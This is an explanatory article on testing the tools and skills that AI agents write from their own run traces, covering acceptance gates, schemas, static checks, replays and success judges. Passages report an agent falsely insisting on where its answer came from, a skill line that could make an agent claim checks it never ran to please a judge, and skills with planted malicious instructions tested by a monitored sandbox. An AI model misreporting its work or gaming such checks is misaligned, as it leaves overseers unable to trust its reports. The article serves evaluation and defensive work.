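# Testing the tools that AI agents write from their own traces, before and after release

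## How an agent turns its traces into a tool, and how the result can be wrong

An AI agent is software in which a large language model works through a task step by step. The model reads the current situation, chooses an action, such as a database query, a click on a web page or a line of code, gets the result back and chooses again, until it finishes or gives up. A trace is the record of one run. It contains the user's request, the model's messages, every call to an outside function with its arguments and results, and the outcome. Many papers use the term "trajectory" instead.

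Agents that do similar work every day leave many similar traces, and developers increasingly have them turn those traces into tools. Here, a "tool" is any reusable procedure that an agent has written from traces and that later runs use. It can be a program, a fixed workflow or a page of instructions. A "function" is something ready-made, such as a search engine or a payment service, which much of the literature also calls a tool. A tool's source traces are the traces the agent wrote it from.

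*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) illustrates the motive for building such tools with a hypothetical office task. To send an employee's passport to the HR department, an agent looks up the employee, fetches the document, looks up HR's address and sends an email. The language model must run again between calls, even though the sequence requires no new reasoning. If many requests use the same sequence, one combined function can replace it.

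The savings can be large. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that handles tens of thousands of cloud-network incidents a month. When the agent investigates an incident freely, it uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill model use), while a finished program uses none. Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by programs rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. The figures cover the whole platform and there was no control group, so other changes in those months may explain part of the fall in cost.

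Speed and consistency are the other two reasons. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, which records one run of a periodic chore and replays it without the model. A job that fetches the weather and logs it took 0.90 seconds on average instead of 7.82, and 100 replays followed exactly the same steps.

Written instructions save less, because a model still has to read and follow them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MUSE-Autoskill* that writing one set of instructions takes about 364,000 tokens. They calculate that the agent saves that many tokens after roughly three uses, compared with using instructions written by people. Compared with using no instructions, their medians imply a saving of about 80,000 tokens a run, so it would take between four and five uses to save as many tokens as the writing took.

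The idea goes back at least to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent playing Minecraft stored working programs in a library and called them again later. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), web-browsing agents wrote down routines in text.

### From traces to tool

Most systems start by selecting successful traces. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. They had a model write instructions from five traces at a time, varying the mix from five successes to five failures, and tried the instructions with two agents on three benchmarks. In all six combinations, the agent did better with instructions from successes alone than with no instructions, and worse with instructions from failures alone. On one set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent succeeded 59% of the time unaided, 75% with instructions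 from successes and 52% with instructions from failures. Failed traces can still be useful if the cause of the failure is identified. *Trace2Skill* (2026) has a model look for the decision that caused a failure and test its diagnosis by repairing the output.

The next step is to clean the trace, since a raw trace is full of retries, documentation lookups and dead ends. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) could mark about half the calls in a typical recurring task as removable. Leaving such calls in can make agents perform worse. Jiang and colleagues gave agents either lightly cleaned traces or instructions distilled from the same traces. Agents given the instructions did 6 points better, and the researchers attributed much of the gap to failed branches and irrelevant exploration in the traces. Cleaning can also remove calls that the task needs. An agent that fetches pages one, two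 and three of a list makes nearly the same call three times, and a careless clean-up would treat two of them as retries.

The third step replaces particular values with parameters. Wang, Mao and colleagues turned "dry cat food" into a slot for any product name. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a benchmark for reusing traces, uses "binding" for a value that the agent has to establish afresh each time, such as a user, a record number, a file or a date. It points out that a literal replay can fail even when the workflow behind it is still sound. The LOOP engine does this step mechanically. It searches the text that the recorded run wrote to file and replaces any stretch that matches the result of an earlier step with a placeholder. It takes the longest match first, so that "Beijing, sunny, 25C" becomes one placeholder before the shorter match "Beijing" can break it up. The hard part in any system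 is knowing which values vary. A city name that appears in every trace may be a fixed part of the job or a coincidence, and the traces alone often don't show which.

Then the agent (or a program working from the trace) writes the tool. Malik's system lists the calls in order, detects the conditions that determined which path the agent chose, infers the format of each input and output, works out which earlier results each step needs, and marks where a person had to approve.

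Last, an acceptance gate decides whether the tool enters the library for later runs to use. Gates vary widely in strictness. The LOOP engine requires only one recorded run, with no error words in the results, no file edits of a type that replays badly, and at least one step that writes a file. At Microsoft, a free investigation becomes a partly fixed workflow only after at least ten successful runs, 90% of which took the same actions, with no safety violations. Turning that workflow into a pure program requires fifty more successful runs, near-perfect agreement in the model's remaining decisions, a full set of tests and a human review. ASI, a system for web agents described in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), falls between these two in strictness. It admits a new function only if the agent can solve the original task again with it. Some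 gates are weaker than they sound. Lin and colleagues block a tool until its bundled tests pass, but only 8% of the 50 tools they examined came with any tests, and the rest went through looser checks on whether they ran.

### Program, workflow or written skill

A tester's options depend on the form the tool takes. A program runs without a model, so a tester can read every line, feed it chosen inputs and expect the same behaviour from the same inputs and starting state. Wang, Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for their engine, in which the number and sequence of steps never change between replays. The proof does not show that the steps are right. A program that handles a certain kind of order wrongly will do so every time, which at least makes the fault easy to reproduce.

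A workflow fixes the steps but leaves some decisions to a model, such as whether an error message indicates a hardware fault. In Malik's version, the model may interpret, classify or summarise, but the action has to fit a set format. The tester can treat the fixed steps as a program and check each remaining decision separately, using a list of inputs with known right answers. Those decisions need repeated trials because a model can answer the same question differently at different times.

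The third form is the written skill, a document of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent loads and follows. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, describe its parts as a main document, supporting resources and the conditions under which it applies. Most recent studies concern this form. Anyone can read a skill, but testers can only measure how it works with a particular agent and model, and the result may not hold for other agents or models. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, skills that Codex wrote raised Codex's own score by 2.7 points but did not raise the score of Hermes, another agent running on the same model.

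The agent may also not use the skill. As Jiang and colleagues enlarged the library from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were the intended ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while success on the tasks stayed stable. So a successful run is weak evidence for a skill unless the trace confirms that the agent read it and acted on it. When skills do help, they seem to do so mostly by making the agent's procedure more reliable. The same group labelled 65.7% of cases this way and only 4.5% as involving a missing fact.

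### An invented example: the refund tool

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. Three customers write in about lamps that arrived broken, and each attaches a photo. Each time, the agent looks up the order, looks at the photo, emails the customer that the money is on its way, and calls the payment service to refund the order. All three refunds are correct. The agent then uses these traces to write a program that takes an order number, sends the email and makes the refund. The program works on all three original orders, but it has five defects.

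The first defect is a copied constant. The payment service asks for a reason, and in all three traces the reason was "damaged in transit", so the program always sends that. A customer who returns a jumper in the wrong size is refunded the right amount, but the shop then bills its courier for damage that never happened. Real tools have this defect too. Lin and colleagues found file names, directory paths and numerical ranges from the source run in some of the skills they inspected, and Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, found column names and an output file from the training tasks turned into rules for every task.

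The second is a missing branch. All three customers in the traces paid by card, so the program refunds everything to the card, even when a customer paid half with a gift voucher and the refund should be split. Some systems cannot express such a choice at all. The LOOP engine, for example, records sequences of steps without conditions.

Third, the order of steps is accidental. The agent happened to send the email before making the refund, which did no harm because every payment went through. The program now always sends the email first, so when a payment fails, the customer has already been told that the money is coming. The order of calls in a trace is poor evidence that one call depends on another. In the travel-planning dialogues that El Yadouni and Li analysed, about four in ten consecutive pairs of calls had no dependency between them.

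The fourth defect, a dropped check, is probably the most dangerous of the five. The agent looked at each photo and judged every time that the lamp was broken. The judgement therefore never changed what happened next, and it left no function call behind. A procedure that builds tools from calls cannot distinguish a check that always passes from no check, so it produces a program that pays anyone who asks, whether or not their lamp is broken.

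Finally, the program makes an interface assumption. It reads the amount from the order system's "total" field and passes it on as euros, which is correct today. If the order system starts giving totals in cents, the refund for a 40-euro lamp becomes 4,000 euros. Similarly, a firmware update at Microsoft changed the format of a command's output and broke a program that read it. Malik reports that the system detected the failure and returned the job to a workflow that used a model, until the tool had proved reliable again. Unlike that program, which visibly failed, the refund program would keep running without an error.

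If the agent had written a skill instead, its instructions could contain the same five faults. A capable agent might notice a voucher and depart from the instructions, or it might follow them exactly. The defect would then appear in some runs but not others, which makes it harder to test for.

### Success checks, false passes and generalisation

Every test of a tool needs a success check, which decides whether a run succeeded. The check can be a test of the final state, a second model acting as judge, a person, or the agent's own report. A false pass is a run that the check accepts although the agent or tool did not do the task correctly. If the shop's check only tests whether the right sum reached the customer, the jumper refund with the wrong reason is a false pass, and so is a refund for a lamp that was never broken. More runs would not reveal these errors, because the check does not cover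 the reason for a refund or whether the item was broken.

False passes let bad traces in as models to copy during selection, and they make bad tools look good during testing. *Voyager* and *Agent Workflow Memory* both relied on a language model to judge which runs had succeeded, so any mistake it made could go straight into the library. Wang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own design. If the first run is valid but poor, the engine repeats it indefinitely.

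Even with a perfect check, success on the source traces is a limited result. A tool fits its source traces if it handles the cases it came from. It generalises if it also handles new cases of the same kind. To measure the difference one needs held-out runs, meaning tests on tasks that played no part in writing, revising or choosing the tool. Piao and colleagues put this into numbers for written skills. The training gain is the rise in success rate, over the same agent without a skill, on the tasks used for writing. The test gain is the same rise on unseen tasks, and

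retention = test gain − training gain.

Retention is a skill's gain on new tasks minus its gain on training tasks, so a skill that adds 20 points on its training tasks and 5 on new ones has a retention of −15. Of 21 skills with a positive training gain, 5 kept all of it on unseen tasks, 13 kept part and 3 kept none. One edit changed "create a summary file when the task requires one" into "always create one"; the success rate rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on the new ones. The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks each and all runs used one model, so the exact split between the three groups is uncertain, but the general pattern that most skills lost some or all of their gain is less so.

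*SkillLearnBench* (2026), a benchmark for skills that agents generate themselves, suggests the opposite. Its skills did about as well on held-out cases as on the case they came from, or slightly better. It attributes the many failures to skills that left out the core logic of the task, rather than to skills that included too much detail from one case. However, the two results are measured differently. Raw success rates also depend on how hard each set of tasks is. In Piao and colleagues' spreadsheet tests, for example, the agent with no skill scored 15 points lower on the new tasks than on the training ones. Retention subtracts out that difference, unlike a plain comparison of two scores.

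A skill that lacks the core of its task will often fail when rerun on its source case, and so will some skills that worked once by luck. One of Lin and colleagues' skills, for controlling a heating simulator, cut success on its source task from 80% to 20% because it relied on a calibration routine that happened to suit the noise in the original run. The refund program is harder to catch because it handles all three of its source orders correctly.

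## Checks made without running the tool

Inspection is the easiest way to get evidence about a tool. A person, a program or a language model reads the code or the instructions and looks for faults. Because the tool doesn't run, no customer receives a refund. A careful reader could probably find two of the refund program's defects, the copied reason and the early email, within minutes.

### Schemas and contracts

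The most mechanical checks use a schema, a formal description of the form that data must take. JSON Schema, a common language for writing schemas, can require certain fields, specify their types, limit numbers to a range and restrict text to a list of allowed values. The schema below describes the request that the refund program sends to the payment service. The field "photo_review" holds the reference number of a completed photo check.

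```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 5000 },
    "reason": { "enum": ["damaged in transit", "wrong size", "not delivered"] },
    "photo_review": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "if": { "properties": { "reason": { "const": "damaged in transit" } } },
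  "then": { "required": ["photo_review"] }
}
```

Under the last two lines, a request with damage as its reason must also include a photo review. The refund program always gives that reason and never checks a photo, so it has no review number to send, and the schema rejects every request it makes. A tester can find this before running the program by comparing the fields the code fills in with the fields the schema requires. But someone who knew that the photo mattered had to write the rule. A system that infers formats from traces, as Malik's does, would find no review number in the three source traces, so it would not require one.

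Suppose a developer adds the photo check, so that the program's requests include a review number and the schema accepts them. If the order system later switches from euros to cents, the program will request a 4,000-euro refund for a 40-euro lamp. The schema will accept this request too, because 4,000 is a positive number below 5,000 and the schema can't detect that the amount is in the wrong unit. Lowering the maximum to 500 would block this refund, but the schema would still accept a 300-euro refund for a 3-euro light bulb.

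To catch the error, a tester needs a rule that relates two values, such as "the refund never exceeds what the customer paid". JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two fields, so testers write such rules as preconditions, which must hold before the tool acts, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. Together these form the tool's contract. For the refund tool, a precondition is that the shop has not already refunded the order, and a postcondition is that the customer got back what they paid. If the postcondition compares the refund with the order system's "total" field, it passes despite the error because both figures are in cents. Comparing the refund with the payment service's record of the original charge would reveal the error.

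A reader can check a tool against its contract before anyone runs it, by following each path through the code. The refund program has only one path, and it sends the email before the payment has gone through.

### What a tool can declare about itself

Many agents use outside functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server lists the functions it offers and the agent's software, the client, calls them. A developer can publish an agent-written tool in the same way. The current specification, set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires every tool to have an input schema and allows an output schema. If a tool has an output schema, the server must return results that conform to it, and the client should check that they do. Since the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has allowed any standard JSON Schema keyword in both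 schemas, including those that express conditions like the photo rule.

A tool can also carry four yes-or-no hints about its effects: whether it only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it deals with outside parties. If a tool has no hints, a client should assume by default that it changes things, may destroy something and is unsafe to repeat.

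These hints only partly fit the refund tool. A developer can use them to indicate that a repeated call might pay the customer twice, but none of the four covers spending money. The Model Context Protocol reference for Python developers contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and a refund adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably mark the tool as non-destructive.

The same reference warns clients never to base decisions on hints from a server they do not trust. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives the example of a server that labels a tool read-only and deletes the user's files anyway. The project advises using network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment) wherever a user needs a guarantee.

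Declarations can also be wrong without any bad intent. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare what 17,030 Python tools declared with what their code did. About 11% of the tools did not match, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the code had an effect that the description left out, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. People checked a sample of 400 comparisons by hand and found only 13 errors. The study covered names, input schemas and written descriptions, but not the four hints. Still, an agent that writes a tool and its declaration from the same traces will probably omit from the declaration whatever it overlooked in the code.

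### Searching for copied names, credentials and constants

Another check is for material copied from the traces that doesn't belong in the tool. A simple method is to list every fixed value in the tool and mark those that also occur in the source traces. For the refund program, this would correctly mark "damaged in transit", but also the shop's own email address, which belongs in the tool, so someone who knows the job has to decide which values to remove. Credentials are easier to check because many access keys have a recognisable format and a tool rarely has a good reason to contain one.

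In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks of this sort on 138,133 different public skill files, each named SKILL.md, from 20,556 repositories. They used 31 detectors in seven categories. Fourteen test the requirements of the official skill format, and the other seventeen test good practice, for example whether a file contains credentials, deletes things without asking or works only on one operating system. At least one detector fired on 91.8% of the skills. Some detectors depend on cut-offs, such as maximum file length, so the researchers tried looser and stricter settings on a sample of 10,000 skills. The share flagged ranged from 88.8% to 94.6%.

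Most of the defects were mundane. The largest category, which affected 67% of skills, was problems with the short description that an agent uses to decide whether to load a skill. Just over half the skills had no explanation of when to use them. The next two categories were problems with the content of the main text and with the organisation of code, examples and supporting files. One of the most common individual defects, found in 44.3% of files, was a heading that repeated the skill's name, which wastes a few tokens but is probably harmless. Credentials, personal file paths and commands that skip safety checks together affected 5.8%. The researchers warn against reading the headline figure as "92% of skills are broken".

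To validate the detectors, the team wrote two test files for each one and put the defect in only one of them. Every detector flagged the defective file but not the other. However, the team did not check by hand how often the safety detectors were right about real files, and such detectors can misfire. On ClawHub, a skill marketplace, skill authors filed 108 appeals against security warnings, and 63 of the appeals concerned legitimate security-auditing skills that contained credential-related text.

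About 14% of the files were explicitly marked as AI-generated. Of these, 18.9% had a safety defect, compared with 8.2% of the rest. The marked files were also nearly three times as likely to depend on a particular model, platform or operating system. They are not a random sample of AI-written skills, so the gap may partly reflect which authors leave the mark in. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that many public skills are problem-solving conversations that someone saved as a file, which would explain the leftover paths and model names.

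### Whether a detected defect causes failures

A detector finds a property of a file but doesn't show that the property makes tasks fail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of only one category, faulty descriptions. In a keyword search over 20,000 skills, the right skill came first 88.5% of the time when its description had no defect and 82.6% when it had one. With harder queries, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%. Agents usually choose skills with a language model, so the gap could differ in practice.

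In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether inconsistencies in skills affect actual runs. They examined 575 skills for contradictions between a skill's documents, its code and its environment, such as a documented feature that the code lacks, and confirmed 1,182 contradictions by hand. For each of 49 contradictions, they built a task whose most direct solution ran into the problem. Three models attempted each task with no skill, with the original skill and with a copy in which the researchers had repaired only that contradiction. Programs scored the results by the share of checks passed.

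| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 |

The repair raised Haiku's score by 0.136 and DeepSeek's by only 0.023, although both models read the skill in nearly every run. Haiku failed by following the faulty passage in 30% of its runs and DeepSeek in 12%, because DeepSeek more often noticed the problem and worked around it. The same defect can therefore do much more harm with one model than with another. The tasks were designed to trigger the defects, so the average effect in ordinary use is presumably smaller.

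All three models in the table also did much better with the defective skill than with no skill. An acceptance gate that rejected every skill with a confirmed contradiction would therefore have hurt these agents' performance more than the contradictions did. Repairing the skill is better if it takes little effort, and the obvious place to start is with documented features that don't exist, which accounted for 41 of the 97 runs in which a model failed because it followed a defect.

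Some systems add up inspection results into a quality score, and the evidence conflicts on whether these scores predict how much a skill helps. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) compared scores for 62 skills in production use with the improvement each skill brought in live runs. The correlation was −0.02 for a structural score and −0.03 for a language model's judgement. A sample this small can rule out a strong correlation, but not a modest one in either direction. *SkillEval* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of about 0.78 between the improvements predicted from its document scores and those observed, but its sample mixed good skills with weak ones, some of them weakened on purpose. Such scores can probably separate a bad document from a decent one, but they seem much less able to rank skills that are already good enough to be in production. Similarly, in *SkillGenBench*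 (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate skills, the generator whose skills looked best on inspection was not the one whose skills did best on tasks drawn from code and documents.

### Combining inspection with a supervised run

Inspection can also miss harm that arises only when an agent uses the tool. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* describes a public skill for publishing agent transcripts. The skill passed all 11 checks in a static review, although the review skipped the security scan. In a single trial with a planted fake access key, the skill's script left the key in an intermediate file, and the agent cleaned only the final file.

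*TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2027), a paper due at a conference in July 2027, describes a system, also called TRUSS, that writes skills and checks them against nine safety properties. It checks three by reading the whole package, including whether the skill stays within the data it may use. Two require a run, such as whether the agent's report of what it did matches what happened, and four require both. The system also lists what the skill is supposed to achieve and looks for evidence that the procedure could achieve it. If reading cannot settle a question, the system specifies what to observe during the run.

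A skill that passes this inspection goes to a test agent in a disposable sandbox with made-up data and mock web services. A monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and any action it blocks still counts against the skill. TRUSS traces each failure to the passage that caused it, rewrites that passage and starts again from the first inspection.

The researchers tested detection on 84 pairs of skills, one clean and one with a malicious instruction added. A language model that simply judged the files found 19% of the malicious ones. TRUSS's inspection stage, a structured reading of the files without running them, found 94%. Inspection plus a run found all of them with no false alarms. However, planted instructions may be easier to spot in a text than a check that an agent left out by accident.

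Repair was harder. In 155 test cases with built-in attacks, TRUSS's repairs cut the attack success rate from 39% to 19% for GPT-5.5 and from 46% to 30% for GPT-5.4. A run can only reveal behaviour that its scenario triggers. TRUSS also wrote skills for the 187 tasks of *SkillGenBench*, which raised the agent's success rate from 17% to 53%. With first drafts by the same model, without the checks and revisions, the rate was 30%. TRUSS was given each task's specification before writing, so these results are weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

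### What inspection can rule out

Inspecting a program can settle some questions for every possible input, which no number of test runs can do. If nothing in the refund program can reach the function that closes customer accounts, the program will never close one. A reader can also rule out a missing required field, a forbidden value or a password written into the code. The schema used to check fields and values can go out of date when the interface changes. Inspecting a written skill gives weaker assurance, because an agent may use a command that isn't in its instructions.

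Whether a tool generalises depends partly on the new cases, which are not in the tool's file. Han and colleagues compared tasks that used exactly the same spreadsheet skill and found that its benefit differed by up to 66.7 percentage points between tasks. Any score based on the skill's document alone would have been the same for every task. The refund program has no line about vouchers that an inspector could fault. Someone who knows that customers pay with vouchers may notice the gap, but someone who has only the program and its three source traces has no reason to look for it.

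## Replaying the tool on its own traces, and judging success

The simplest way to test a new tool is to run it on one of the tasks recorded in the traces it was written from. The tester already has the starting conditions and knows what a correct result looks like. If the tool can't repeat a job the agent has done, there is little point in trying it on anything else.

### How ASI tests a new program

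ASI has web agents turn their own browsing into short Python functions, and uses a replay to decide whether to accept them. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the model writes one or more functions from the trace.

ASI tests new functions by setting the agent the same task again, but it fixes the opening steps of the run. Otherwise the agent might not use the functions, because there are many other ways through a website, and Wang and colleagues found that agents don't always use new functions when they're available.

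In the researchers' example, an agent searches a shop's customer reviews for the word "satisfied" and reports the answer, which is 2. It clicks "Marketing", clicks "All Reviews", types "satisfied" into the search box, clicks "Search" and sends the user the message "2". From this trace the model writes one function that opens the reviews page and another that searches it. It then rewrites the trace to call them:

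```python
open_marketing_reviews()
search_reviews("satisfied")
send_msg_to_user("2")
```

Before running this, ASI deletes every ordinary step after the last call to a new function. In this example, the only such step is the message that gives the user the answer. If ASI kept the message, the run would end with the right answer whatever the two functions did. The search function could type the word into the wrong box, and the user would still receive a "2". Instead, ASI runs the two function calls, and the agent then has to read the number off the page they opened.

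ASI then accepts the functions if the run meets three conditions: the model judge rates the task as solved, the run calls at least one new function, and every such call changes the environment. The last condition filters out, for example, a function that clicks a button with no effect. It suits web browsing, where even a search changes the page, but it would wrongly reject a tool that only looks up a record in a database.

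This design can accept a faulty function, because the agent may take as many ordinary steps after the function calls as the task's limit allows. A capable agent could notice that a search had gone wrong, redo it by hand and report the right number, and the function would still meet all three conditions.

### Whether the test improves the library

ASI's programs passed the test in 15.6% of turns. *Agent Workflow Memory*, which saves routines as text and has no such test, added a routine in 31.4%. The judge accepted a similar number of traces for both (58 for ASI and 70 for the text system), so the test probably explains much of the difference. The other 84% of ASI's turns may not all have produced faulty programs, because the model could also decide that a trace contained nothing worth turning into a function.

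The researchers compared the systems on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on sandboxed websites that include a shop, a forum and a map service. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks without learning, 36.3% with text workflows and 40.4% with ASI. The benchmark's own programs scored the tasks, so the improvement can't come from ASI's model judge passing failed attempts.

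However, ASI differs from the text system in two ways. It tests what it saves, and it gives the agent functions to call instead of text to read. A further experiment, on the shopping site alone, tried to separate the two:

| What the agent received | Tested by replay | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text routines to read | No | 32.6% |
| Programs to read but not call | Yes | 36.4% |
| Programs rewritten as text to read | Yes | 39.0% |
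| Programs to call | Yes | 40.1% |

The best estimate of the effect of testing is the 6.4-point difference between tested and untested text, but this is probably too high. In their main results, Wang and colleagues give 34.8% for the text system on the same site, which would reduce the difference to 4.2 points. The tested text also started out as short functions with one purpose each, while the untested routines often contained redundant steps or mixed two jobs. That could have made the tested text more useful even without a test. Still, letting the agent call the programs added only about one point over reading the same content as text, so most of ASI's advantage on this site seems to come from a better library.

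### Faults that the source task hides

The main weakness of ASI's test is that it reuses the task the function was written from. Any value copied from the trace is correct for that task, so a function with hard-coded values can pass. `open_marketing_reviews`, for instance, contains the names of two links, which does no harm on the site it came from. When Wang and colleagues moved ASI's functions from the test shop to the website of the retailer Target, a function for sorting products stopped working because it chose an option from a drop-down menu, while Target's site opens a sidebar. Agents often noticed such mismatches and rarely tried to use the functions.

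Deleting the final steps doesn't help either if the answer is inside the function. If the search function ended by sending the message "2", there would be no later step to delete, and the run would pass. ASI's prompt includes an instruction to keep answers out of the rewritten trace, but none of the three conditions checks whether the model followed it.

The refund program works on its three source orders, so it would pass a replay of each one despite its five defects. A replay would catch cruder faults, such as a misspelled field name or a call to a function that doesn't exist. It would also show if the agent had left the first customer's order number in the code, but only if the tester replays the second or third order. ASI tests a function only on the task it came from. Replaying every source trace takes little extra work and exposes constants that differ between the traces, though not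 those they share.

If a model takes part in the run, one replay is only one sample. Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a guide based on made-up data from a fictional lender, compares repeated runs of an unchanged agent on 40 questions. The average scores differed by at most 0.03, but on 11 of the questions the agent called different functions the second time. A written skill therefore needs several replays per source trace, while a pure program needs only one.

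For written skills, a tester can also have a different model do the replay. In *Evidence Over Plans*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2026) let a strong "teacher" model attempt each of 86 tasks up to seven times. The teacher's work on a task became a skill only after a run had passed that task's fixed test program. Weaker "student" models then tried the tasks with the skills. One student, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.52 on average with these skills and 0.47 with skills written by people, where 1 means complete success on every task.

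A student's success is better evidence that a skill works than a second success by the teacher, because the teacher might have succeeded without it. But the teacher received a summary of the test results after each failed attempt, and the material for the skill included a record of the tests passed. The skill could therefore pass on knowledge of the test as well as the job. The students' gains were fairly stable when the teacher had needed up to three attempts, but erratic when it had needed more. Zhou and colleagues also found that skills helped less when the teacher had kept refining one plan than when it had switched between approaches. They think the refinements suited the teacher but were too hard for the weaker models.

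### Replay when nobody can reset the environment

These replays need an environment that the tester can return to its starting state. A real payment service offers no such thing, and a replay there would either fail or pay the customer twice. Shao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Lifting Traces to Logic*, describe a method that needs only the trace. It presents the program with a state recorded in the trace and compares the program's actions from there with the actions that the agent actually took. The comparison skips internal steps, such as working out which object to pick up. If every action matches, the program is consistent with the trace from that state onwards. A program's score over all traces is

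score = number of recorded states from which it is consistent − λ × size of the program,

where λ sets how much the size counts. Without the second term, a program that simply listed every recorded action would do as well as one that captured the rule behind them.

The programs in this study can contain conditions. For example, a program can open a fridge, check whether an apple is there, and search elsewhere if it isn't. Recorded states can test both branches only if the traces contain both cases. If the apple was always in the fridge, the tester has no state in which to try the search. And once a program departs from the trace, the tester can't tell what would have happened next, because nobody recorded it.

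More seriously, this method measures agreement with the agent, which may have been wrong or just lucky. The refund program copies the agent's order of steps, so it matches perfectly. A corrected program that made the payment before sending the email would fail the comparison at its first action. The comparison also wouldn't reveal that the photo check is missing. Replay against recorded states is a useful quick filter, particularly for tools that take irreversible actions, but a person should examine any mismatch before rejecting the tool.

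### What the success check looks at

Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals*, the documentation for testing add-ons to its coding agent, lists some common ways to decide whether a run succeeded: checking that the reply contains a text pattern, checking that the agent called a particular function, or having a second model judge the reply against written criteria. Benchmarks such as WebArena also use programs to check what the run achieved.

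A test of the final state takes few resources to run and returns the same result every time, but it checks only what its author thought to look up. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes a test of a travel-planning agent at Google. In 25 simulated conversations, the user changed the trip partway through, for example by moving the dates. The agent ignored the change in four cases. In three of those, it stored the new details correctly but gave the user the old ones in its final message, so a test of the stored itinerary would have passed.

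A check that reads only the final message can also fail runs that met the criteria. In October 2026 Google published lessons from building a plugin that gives coding agents skills and functions for working with its cloud service. According to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, Google first had a model judge the agents' final answers. In a test with 11 prompts, the judge failed three runs that had met the criteria. For a task about clearing out unused cloud resources, one criterion might be that the agent checks a command's syntax before running it. If the agent does so but doesn't mention it, the final answer gives the judge no evidence of the check. Google responded by judging the process from the record of calls, commands and parameters.

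Three runs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mechanism is plausible. For anyone improving a skill against such a judge, the easiest way to raise the score is to add a line telling the agent to mention its syntax checks, even though that line doesn't make the agent run them.

An agent's own account can also be false. Sentry's *AI agent tradeoffs* (2026) describes a conference assistant that named Sam Altman and Jensen Huang when asked about famous speakers. When the developer asked for the source, the assistant insisted that Altman's name came from the conference data and named the function it had called. It had called that function, but the function returns only the conference's themed tracks, with no speakers. A check that only confirmed the call would therefore have appeared to support the assistant's claim. The post suggests a simple program that checks whether each person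 named in an answer appears in the function's output or the list of speakers.

A correct answer can come from a bad procedure. In Snowflake's lending example, 8 of 40 correct answers took the wrong path through the available functions. An agent might filter by the wrong date and still get the right total because no loans fell between that date and the correct one. This is a defect in a tool that will run thousands of times, and a check on the answer alone would miss it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators have to examine the whole trace, including any shortcuts.

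A test is too strict if it fails every run that departs from the expected steps. In September 2026, Google advised developers to require specific steps only in simple tasks with one best solution, according to ITmedia's *AIコーディング、スコア低下の理由をベンチマークは答えない*. In complex tasks, a model may find an unexpected route that is correct, so it works better to judge the outcome more loosely. For the refund tool, a tester might require the photo check, and require payment before the email, but allow the look-ups in any order.

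Model judges can assess all this evidence together, but they also make mistakes. In one of Melnyk and Dai's cases, the user had switched to dorm rooms at a particular hostel, and the agent didn't search for them. The general-purpose judge marked this as a failure, but it was only one of five criteria the judge had written for the conversation. The other four passed, so the run scored 0.80 and would have passed an acceptance threshold of 0.75. A different judge marked the same agent down for calling forbidden functions because the judge didn't have the list of functions the agent was allowed to use. Melnyk and Dai recommend trusting the change in a judge's scores between two runs more than any single score. For an important requirement, such as the photo check, a separate yes-or-no criterion is safer than making it one part of an average score.

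A trace can mislead a judge about whether the agent followed a skill. In Google's tests, an agent loaded a skill with instructions on how to search the documentation, then searched without following them. It had loaded the skill and started the search in the same turn, but the software didn't pass the instructions to the model until the next turn. A chronological list of calls would show the agent loading the skill and then searching without following it, suggesting that the agent disobeyed or the skill was badly written. To tell these cases apart, a judge needs a log that records which calls ran in parallel and when the model received each piece of text.

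### Live runs and plan-only runs

Google also ran its tasks both live and plan-only. In live runs, the agent carried out the task with working credentials in an isolated test environment. In plan-only runs, it had no credentials and described the steps it would take. Only live runs can show whether the commands work and whether the agent is careful about deleting things, but a live run that stops early doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

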